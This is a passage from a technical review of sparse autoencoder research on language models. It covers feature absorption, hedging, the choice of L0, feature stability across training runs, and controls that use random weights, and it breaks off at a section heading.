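Yin and colleagues started from trained SAEs for three language models, copied all the weights, and continued training with a new encoder function at the same L0. Reconstruction improved in each case. To check whether further training alone explained this, they ran a control in which the weights could change but the new function couldn't. For SAEs that had started with ReLU, most of the improvement came from letting the function change. The encoder's function therefore affects reconstruction even when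 L0 doesn't change. Because the experiment began with trained SAEs, however, it provides little evidence about which concepts an SAE would find if trained from scratch.

A comparison from July 2026 shows that results can be misleading when the rest of the training is not controlled. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that stand for a single word, which are convenient for comparing SAEs because it is easy to check that two latents stand for the same word. The researchers removed each latent's contribution from the model's activations and measured how far the word dropped in the model's ranking of likely next words and how much the later layers changed.

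They first compared 627 pairs of latents for the same words in two small Gemma models. One latent in each pair came from a BatchTopK SAE and the other from GemmaScope, a published set of JumpReLU SAEs. Removing the BatchTopK latent had a clearly larger effect on later layers than removing the GemmaScope latent, and a slightly larger effect on the word's rank. This could easily be mistaken for evidence that competition between latents produces features that matter more to the model.

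Cho and colleagues then compared TopK with JumpReLU in SAEs of the same width, trained on the same layer of the same model. In this comparison of 142 latents, removing the JumpReLU latents affected the word's rank more than removing the TopK latents did. They conclude that the activation function can't explain the first result, which leaves the training data, the SAE width and the rest of the training setup as possible causes.

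The evidence for this reversal is limited. The second comparison covers one early layer, and its main result is only moderately significant (p = 0.036). It also used TopK, not BatchTopK, and those two rules gave completely different results in Korznikov's synthetic test. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that JumpReLU finds more important features, but it does show that a difference between two published sets of SAEs is poor evidence about their sparsity rules, even when both sets are for the same model.

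The same problem affects the largest difference Cho and colleagues found. Removing a single-word latent from LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, usually had little effect on how strongly the same layer pointed to that word. The word's rank stayed within twice its original value in 96% to 98% of cases, compared with 62% to 71% for GemmaScope on the Gemma-2 models. LlamaScope's makers trained its SAEs with TopK and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards. But the language model, the width and the training data also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to TopK.

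Cho and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on a single middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Single-word latents made up between 0.92% and 0.99% of each type's dictionary, so the share of these simple concepts hardly varied, though the words were not necessarily the same.

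## How the amount of sparsity changes the features

In the models of the visual cortex, the number of active units mattered more than the penalty's formula. There is reason to expect something similar in SAEs, because when one feature never occurs without another, all the common penalties favor the same wrong dictionary. Changing the formula therefore doesn't help much. The number of latents an SAE can activate makes a larger difference.

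### A bias that the penalties share

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, each of length one. The child never occurs without the parent, just as "dog" never occurs without "pet". An input contains either the parent alone, which gives the activation $p$, or both, which gives $p + c$.

A dictionary with one latent per feature needs two latents to reconstruct $p + c$, each at strength 1. If the child's latent instead has the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, it reconstructs $p + c$ by itself at strength $\sqrt{2}$. The parent's latent still reconstructs $p$ when the parent occurs alone, so both dictionaries give perfect reconstruction.

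| Code for $p + c$ | L0 | L1 | Log | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| Merged latent | 1 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

The merged code is also sparser by the kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini measures. L0 and L1 gave different results for "Canada", but all seven measures from that example give the same result here. Replacing L1 with L0 therefore doesn't remove the incentive to merge, and may strengthen it, since merging cuts L0 by half and L1 by only 29%. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but merging frees one of the $k$ places for another feature, which improves reconstruction when $k$ is too small to include every useful feature.

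L0 and L1 do differ in how they reward partial merging. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, analyzed a gradual version in which the parent's latent has strength $1 - \delta$ on $p + c$ and the child's latent supplies the missing $\delta p$. If directions keep a length of one, the L1 norm is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. (Their proof lets the child's direction grow longer, so L1 falls all the way to 1, but the conclusion is the same.) With L1, every small step towards merging pays off. L0 stays at 2 until $\delta$ reaches 1, so it rewards only a complete merger.

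The merged latent represents the parent and child at a fixed ratio of strengths. If the parent has strength $a$ and the child has strength 1, the merged latent alone leaves a squared error of $(a-1)^2/2$. For $a = 1.2$ this is only 0.02, so an L0 penalty with $\lambda$ above 0.02 still favors using the merged latent alone. In one toy SAE trained with L1, where the parent's strength varied a little, the parent's latent had an activation of only 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and it switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

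### Absorption, splitting and hedging

Chanin and colleagues call this merging absorption. The child's latent includes the parent's direction, so the parent's latent stops being active when the child is present. For example, a latent for "starts with S" might be active on most words that start with S but not on "short", because a latent for "short" includes the "starts with S" direction. Someone who labels the first latent from its strongest examples would not notice that it misses "short".

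Splitting can happen when the parent always occurs with one of several children. A word that starts with L starts with either a capital or a lowercase letter, so an SAE can have a latent for each and no general "starts with L" latent. Chanin and colleagues found this pair of latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Splitting is usually less harmful than absorption because the two latents together still cover the parent, and a person can recognize both.

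Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the simplest case, an SAE with a single latent for two features. Suppose the child is present on a share $q$ of the parent's inputs, and the latent's direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$. The average squared error on those inputs is

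$$(1-q)\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q/(1-q)$. The best direction is therefore never exactly the parent's, unless the child never occurs. With $q = 0.2$, it contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent, and the trained SAE had learned a ratio of about a quarter.

The reconstruction error causes this blend, not the sparsity penalty. Raising the L1 penalty didn't remove it, because the latent is active on the same inputs whether or not it includes the second feature. When the second feature could also occur alone but was more common alongside the first, a strong L1 penalty prevented the blend, since a blended latent would have been active on more inputs. When the second feature was less common alongside the first, the latent included a negative share of it, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this.

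| | Latents the SAE learns | Main problem | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One for each kind of parent | A person may find only some of them | Wider SAEs |
| Absorption | The parent, and a merged latent for the child | The parent's latent has gaps | Wider SAEs |
| Hedging | A blend of features | The direction is wrong | Narrower SAEs |

Changing the width therefore reduces one problem but worsens another, and so does using a Matryoshka SAE. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct activations using only its first few latents, then a larger group, and so on. A gap in a general latent would make those early reconstructions worse, which discourages absorption. In a toy model from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a standard SAE absorbed the parent features and a Matryoshka SAE did not. But the small inner dictionaries are effectively narrow SAEs,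 so they hedge more.

Removing absorption also doesn't guarantee that a latent for the child will ever activate. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 penalty of weight $\lambda$ and a correct latent for the parent. If the child adds a component of strength $\alpha$, the SAE should activate a separate latent for it only if $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$, as with hard thresholding.

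Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder direction, while hedging adds some, so the two can partly cancel out. Chanin and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by giving each inner level of a Matryoshka SAE about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This SAE scored better on several benchmarks than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, but a single setting can't balance the two effects for every feature.

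### How common these errors are in language models

The absorption study used first letters because it is easy to check which letter a word starts with. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each first letter from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then looked for the corresponding latents in GemmaScope's SAEs. No SAE's latents detected the letters as well as the probes did.

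In one SAE with an L0 of 59, the best latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. It was about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent, but about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing this latent made the model much less confident about the first letter, but removing only the part of it outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the latent's label, "short", does not mention.

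Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama-3.2-1B. Among the GemmaScope SAEs, it was more common in those with a lower L0 or more latents. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

Karvonen and colleagues' score also covers partial absorption. They measure how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, then calculate the share that comes from the absorbing latents. In the parent and child example, this share is $\delta$. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports average absorption scores of 24% to 36% for SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2-2B, with a spread of about 20 percentage points around each average. Those SAEs explained only 17% to 22% of the variance, so they may not be typical.

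It is less clear whether absorption would persist with the right L0. The absorption study also trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 synthetic features to show that absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. It set $k$ to 2, but the stated probabilities give an average of 2.14 active features. The SAE therefore had slightly too few active latents, so merging two of them could reduce its reconstruction error. With a large enough $k$, the dictionaries with and without the merge would both reconstruct the data perfectly, and TopK training would not favor the merged one.

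To measure hedging, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been compensating for a missing feature, its direction should change once that feature gets its own latent. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected by chance.

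SAEs for Gemma-2-2B showed some hedging at every width tested, up to 65,536 latents, and far more at 4,096 or below. In one case, researchers added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files. A very low L0 also increased hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a small dictionary did. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because L1 discourages some positive blends.

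### When too few latents can be active

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) studied this problem in a toy model with five features. When L0 was slightly too low, four latents each took on part of the feature they were correlated with. When the correlations were negative, they took on a negative amount of it instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two rarely occur together.

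They also proved that when $k$ is too small, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Take a TopK SAE with the correct directions, and tilt latent $i$ slightly towards feature $j$, so that its direction is proportional to $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$. On some inputs both features are present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but latent $j$ misses the top $k$. The error in the plane of these two features is then

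$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

If the strengths are 2 and 1, a tilt of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers this error from 1 to 0.63. The same tilt raises the error from 0 to 0.04 on inputs that contain feature $i$ without feature $j$, and to 0.05 on inputs where both latents are active. For a small tilt, the benefit is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the harm to $\varepsilon^2$, so some tilt always lowers the average error. Training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

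This proof doesn't explain the negative shares, because a small positive tilt always helps when strengths are positive. The decoder's offset, which the proof leaves out, probably explains them. In the hedging experiments, the offset learned the average amount of a feature that had no latent. A latent then only has to correct for the difference from that average, which is negative if the missing feature is rarer than usual when the latent is active.

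Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built a larger toy model with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. On average 11 features were active, which they call the model's true L0. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a blend of features, and the most common features were affected most. With an L0 of 18, some latents were also blends, but many were still correct.

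### Why plots of sparsity against reconstruction can mislead

Researchers often compare SAE methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they judge the method with the lower error at a given L0 to be better. To test this practice, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the 50 true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with blended latents.

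On a typical input, the correct SAE has to leave out about six features, and it loses everything they contributed. The trained SAE can include a bit of those features in the latents that remain active. Trained SAEs therefore had lower error throughout the range below the true L0. A plot of error against L0 in this range would lead researchers to reject a method that found exactly the right features.

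The problem also occurs when L0 is too high, as in Bal's tiny network, where the SAEs with the best reconstruction recovered the fewest features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates more realistic synthetic data, with over 16,000 features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. On this data, a type of SAE with a more elaborate search for its codes improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true features.

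Reconstruction error still shows how much of an activation an SAE misses. It can also test whether the dictionary is correct if L0 is exactly right and the data are sparse sums of features, because the correct dictionary can then rebuild nearly everything. But if the correct L0 is 200, comparing the reconstruction error of two sparsity rules at an L0 of 50 may measure which rule is better at blending features.

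### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

Nobody can look up the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of blending in the SAE itself. Their first measure, the decoder-projection score, works as follows:

1. Take an activation and calculate how far it extends along every latent's decoder direction, including those of inactive latents.
2. Sort these projections from largest to smallest.
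3. Read off the value in position $n$, where $n$ is much larger than the number of active latents, and repeat over many activations.

A latent that far down the list should be unrelated to the input, so its projection should be close to zero. If many latents contain a share of the same common feature, they all overlap with any activation that contains it. Suppose that in the five-feature model, four latents each include 0.2 of the fifth feature, and the input contains that feature and one other, both at strength 1. The third-largest projection should be 0, but the blending raises it to about 0.2.

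The researchers trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents at a range of L0 values and found that an $n$ of about half the dictionary worked best. They compared the score with results from more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect labeled concepts from a few latents. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and probing worked best around that same L0. The score had a clear minimum for Llama-3.2-1B. For Gemma-2-2B it stayed almost flat at higher L0, so researchers could use it to tell when L0 was too low but not to choose the best of the higher values.

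On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK SAEs scored lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250, whatever the value of $n$. Most of the public SAEs examined had an L0 below 100. If the lowest scores do mark the correct L0, many published latents could be blends of several concepts.

The ICML version of the paper uses a simpler measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, which can be computed from the dictionary without activations. In the five-feature example, this average is 0 for the correct dictionary and about 0.10 for the blended one. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0. In the language models, it was lowest near the best probing results, perhaps at a slightly lower L0 than the first measure indicated.

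The sparsity rule affects how easily researchers can find the right L0. With TopK or BatchTopK, they have to choose L0 directly. In the 50-feature model, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of $\lambda$. This may be because an L0 penalty acts as a hard threshold when features are perpendicular. If those features have strength 1, the same latents stay active for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

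Features in a language model probably vary much more in strength, so the range of suitable $\lambda$ could be far narrower. On Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU SAEs did much better at probing than BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because JumpReLU can learn a separate threshold for each latent.

### Whether a model has one true L0

The toy models in the main experiments have perpendicular features and fewer features than dimensions. Another test put 50 features into 40 dimensions, which is still far less crowded than the tens of thousands of directions in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations. Overlap between latents also counts as a sign of error in both measures. If a model stores related concepts in similar directions, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the correct one.

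The right L0 may also differ between latents. At an L0 of 750, most projections in a BatchTopK SAE were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of large projections had appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think L0 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. The first-letter results also suggest that the best L0 varies by concept. On average, latents for first letters had the best F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 tested.

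These results don't directly contradict the higher estimate, because they test one latent at a time on a narrow task, while the probing results used up to 16 latents on many tasks. But these results do show that the best L0 depends on what a researcher wants to detect. It should also depend on the dictionary's width, since an SAE with latents for only half of a model's features needs fewer active latents than one with latents for all of them.

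Even a complete list of a model's concepts might not determine how many latents should be active. If "North American country" counts as a single feature, "Canada" needs one active latent. If "country" and "North America" are separate features, it needs two. The parent and child dictionaries have the same ambiguity, since both reconstruct every input exactly but have different L0s.

The probing results support the two measures only indirectly, because good probing doesn't guarantee correct latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a more direct check on probing, which compares probing scores with how well SAEs recover 16,384 known synthetic features. The check tests separately whether the latents have the right directions and whether they are active on the right inputs. A score based only on the decoder can't replace the second test, because it wouldn't detect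 the problem with latents like the two in Bal's network that had the right direction but stayed inactive.

If researchers are unsure of the right L0, starting too high seems safer than starting too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to the true value of 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Their procedure for adjusting L0 automatically during training worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of manual tuning on language models.

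## Which features survive retraining and random controls

If a language model's own structure determines which features an SAE finds, researchers should find mostly the same features when they retrain the SAE from different random starting values or with a different dictionary size, training texts or sparsity penalty. If the features change every time, the model's structure can't be the only thing that determines them.

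But a stable list of features can still be wrong. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time on the same data, yet most of the patterns it found in natural images resembled no known receptive field. SAEs can also repeat a mistake across runs. All the common penalties reward merging "dog" with "pet" if a dog never occurs without a pet, so ten SAEs with different seeds and penalties could all contain the merged latent.

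### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting values, differed. The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so they paired the latents one-to-one across the two SAEs, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity between partners. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

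The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all of the other eight. So some latents reappear in most runs and others hardly ever do.

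Agreement across seeds also depended on the sparsity rule. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with L1 agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even at a similar level of sparsity. This may only mean that L1 is easier to optimize, which would make its results more repeatable without making them more accurate. With a fixed dictionary, a search for the lowest-L1 code can't get stuck in a poor local solution, while a search for the best $k$ latents can.

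Korznikov and colleagues also tested the same four types of SAE, none trained with L1, on SynthSAEBench, and TopK did best, as it had in their first synthetic test. With $k$ at 100, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the other three types. TopK may therefore be more accurate on synthetic data, even though it is less repeatable on real activations.

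Agreement between seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or a higher $k$, and rose with longer training. But small dictionaries and low L0 values also produced blended latents in toy models. A researcher who chose settings only to maximize agreement could therefore get SAEs that reliably learn the same blends.

A latent that fails to reappear in a second SAE isn't necessarily wrong. One such latent stood for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The model may represent this concept, and only some SAEs may have room for it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the model's features.

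### What the unstable latents have in common

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. The average was about 75%. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

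The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match, and they used a different model and a dictionary half the size.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents, those that reappeared in at least 95% of runs, did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than switching off four times as many unstable ones. They switched off more unstable latents because those are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. They report the same difference in importance across several types of SAE, so it is not specific to TopK.

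The unstable latents' individual directions changed from seed to seed, but as a group the latents covered much the same part of activation space. This resembles the two-dimensional example in which many pairs of axes rebuilt the same points. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same region but divide it differently. However, the region takes up about 60% of the available dimensions, so a shared region is a much weaker form of agreement than a shared direction.

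Some instability may also come from too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference for Gemma-2-2B.

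| Training activations | ReLU with L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference: their average score was only 0.007 lower, on a scale where 1 means no damage. Two SAEs can therefore preserve predictions about equally well while having almost no latents in common.

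The table adds less evidence that L1 is stable than it appears to, because the L0 values were not matched. BatchTopK had a $k$ of 80 or 160, while two of the ReLU SAEs for the same model had L0 values of roughly 900 and 1,300. The experiment also doesn't seem to have varied the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random values.

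Shared starting values can inflate agreement between training runs. If two directions each keep a similarity of 0.8 with the same starting direction but are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is still 0.64, just short of the usual threshold.

### A penalty on weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make SAEs more consistent with one another by adding a second penalty, the sum of the SAE's squared weights. They kept every decoder direction at length one, so in practice the new penalty affected only the encoder.

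TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds, shared less than 2% of their live latents without the weight penalty and about 35% with it. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents dead, with only 1,699 alive in one SAE with $k$ at 40. Since 35% of 1,699 is about 600, and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage.

Steering also succeeded more often with the weight penalty, in 13.0% of cases compared with 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. Jedryszek and Crook steered the model with one latent at a time, and a second language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's label. However, they could steer only with latents that had a valid label. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but 115 of the 300 from the SAE with the penalty did not. If we count those 115 as failures, the success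 rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, which would fit Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller SAEs agree more. They did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents to test this. Whatever the cause, a setting unrelated to the sparsity rule greatly changed how well SAEs agreed, so researchers comparing two rules need to keep such settings the same.

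### Different sizes and training data

Under Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, larger SAEs should keep the most common features of smaller ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, by training TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for Google's embedding model and 69% for the Llama-based one had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Comparing latents by which texts activated them instead gave 60% and 66%. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

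This is compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in large SAEs. The persistent latents, about 2,900 in total, make up only 2% of the largest dictionary, so they could be very stable even if most of the others changed with every seed.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of texts. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the share was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. Similar data would have raised the share for principal component analysis too, so it doesn't fully explain the overlap between SAEs. But one of the five collections contains the texts of the other four, so some pairs had training data in common. Two SAEs trained on the same texts with different seeds would be a more informative baseline, because comparing them would show how much of the disagreement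 came from the change in data.

Their third test examined parent features that seem to disappear as dictionaries grow. The table shows how often the best latent for texts starting with "a" was active on texts starting with each of three longer prefixes.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

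In the middle row, latents for the longer prefixes had replaced the general one. In the largest SAE, the general latent was back alongside the specific ones, but that SAE had a $k$ of 128, while the two smaller SAEs had a $k$ of 32. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same $k$ as the largest, the dip disappeared. The general latent had gone missing because too few latents could be active at once, not because the dictionary was the wrong size.

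These are the most encouraging results on stability so far, but all the SAEs used TopK, so the results can't show whether the same features would survive a change of penalty. They also may not hold for activations inside a language model, which has a separate vector for each token at each layer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those activations next.

There was some agreement between the two embedding models. About 11,000 latents in each model's largest SAE had a counterpart in the other's, with a correlation of at least 0.7 between their activity across texts. These included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code. The models may have learned the same features, or the SAEs may be picking up patterns in the texts that almost any model would preserve.

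### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs to learn its features at all to do well on the usual benchmarks. They trained SAEs in which one part stayed random, and compared them with fully trained SAEs:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder can still learn when to activate each latent.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
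- In the frozen encoder, the weights that compute each latent's score are random and never change. The SAE can still learn the thresholds and the decoder.

They report that the best random version and the trained SAE scored nearly the same: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a latent's label to predict which texts activate that latent. The probing scores are for a single latent, and chance is 0.50. Editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

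But no single random version achieved all these scores. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

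Of the three, the SAE with the frozen decoder is best at probing. This is not very surprising, because probing depends on when latents are active. The encoder controls that, and this SAE's encoder was trained. The SAE lacked only the right directions, though the ones it had weren't entirely arbitrary, since Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same overall shape as the real activations.

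The frozen encoder is a harder test of whether latents have to learn when to be active. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, but some had sensible labels even though random numbers determined what each latent responds to.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the decoder's directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature if training can't move them outside their permitted range. But a latent with a similarity of 0.6 could still be quite useful for editing.

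The paper's own results support this. With equally random starting directions, the editing score was 0.56 when the decoder was frozen and 0.68 when each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point. Under the second limit, a direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 to a feature at right angles to its starting point, yet this small freedom closed most of the gap to the trained SAE.

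Some of the near-equal scores also reflect weak tests. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, but it scored 0.49 in editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained version. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changes and whether the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5.

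Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, even with only three seeds each. They explained more variance in all 30. Training therefore improves SAEs, but the benchmarks reflect much less of the improvement than one would hope. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves.

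The random versions of TopK also stayed competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was specific to that setup. But if trained and partly random SAEs score almost the same on these benchmarks, the benchmarks may also fail to show a real advantage of one sparsity rule over another.

### SAEs for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, instead randomized the language model and trained the SAEs normally. They replaced the weights in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of a similar size. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the model. They then trained TopK SAEs with a $k$ of 32 on the activations.

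In many cases, the latents for models with random weights were about as interpretable as those for trained models, and the reconstructions were similarly good. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced a trained model's token embeddings with random vectors, using a new vector each time a word appeared. Interpretability then fell almost to chance.

The control suggests where the interpretable latents come from. Suppose the inputs to a random layer are sparse sums of features, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

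$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse code $z$ is the same. An SAE can therefore find features in the output that were already in the text, even though the model has learned nothing. Real models also contain nonlinear steps, so the equation alone doesn't show that this happens in them. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can even make their inputs sparser.

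Such latents match something in the activations, since a random model's activations contain information about words, but they don't show what the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues found one clear difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents mostly continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

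Other studies have found larger differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained models. In their own experiments, the gap was wider for the smallest Pythia models. They claim only that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that SAEs find more in trained models, and they don't rule out that SAEs do. The paper was originally called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its new title emphasizes the metrics.

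### How the two kinds of evidence fit together

The stability results and the random controls are compatible because they rule out different explanations for a latent. A frozen random decoder can do reasonably well on benchmarks, but two with different seeds would share practically no directions, because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7. Testing with a new seed would therefore expose a problem that the benchmarks miss.

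Retraining the SAE with a new seed would probably not reveal whether a latent depends on the model's training. Even in an untrained model, a latent for a single word could easily reappear with every seed, because the word always enters the model as the same vector. Researchers would have to compare the trained model with a random one to discover that the latent doesn't depend on training. The table shows what to expect from each test.

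| Where a latent comes from | Reappears with a new seed | Absent from an untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE's random starting values | No | Not a useful test |
| Patterns in the text | Usually | No |
| A bias that all sparsity rules share | Often | Not necessarily |
| A common feature the model learned | Usually | Yes |
| A rare feature the model learned | Sometimes | Yes |

A latent that passes both the retraining and random-control tests could still merge concepts that the model learned separately, such as "pet" and "dog".

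### Separating the penalty from the seed

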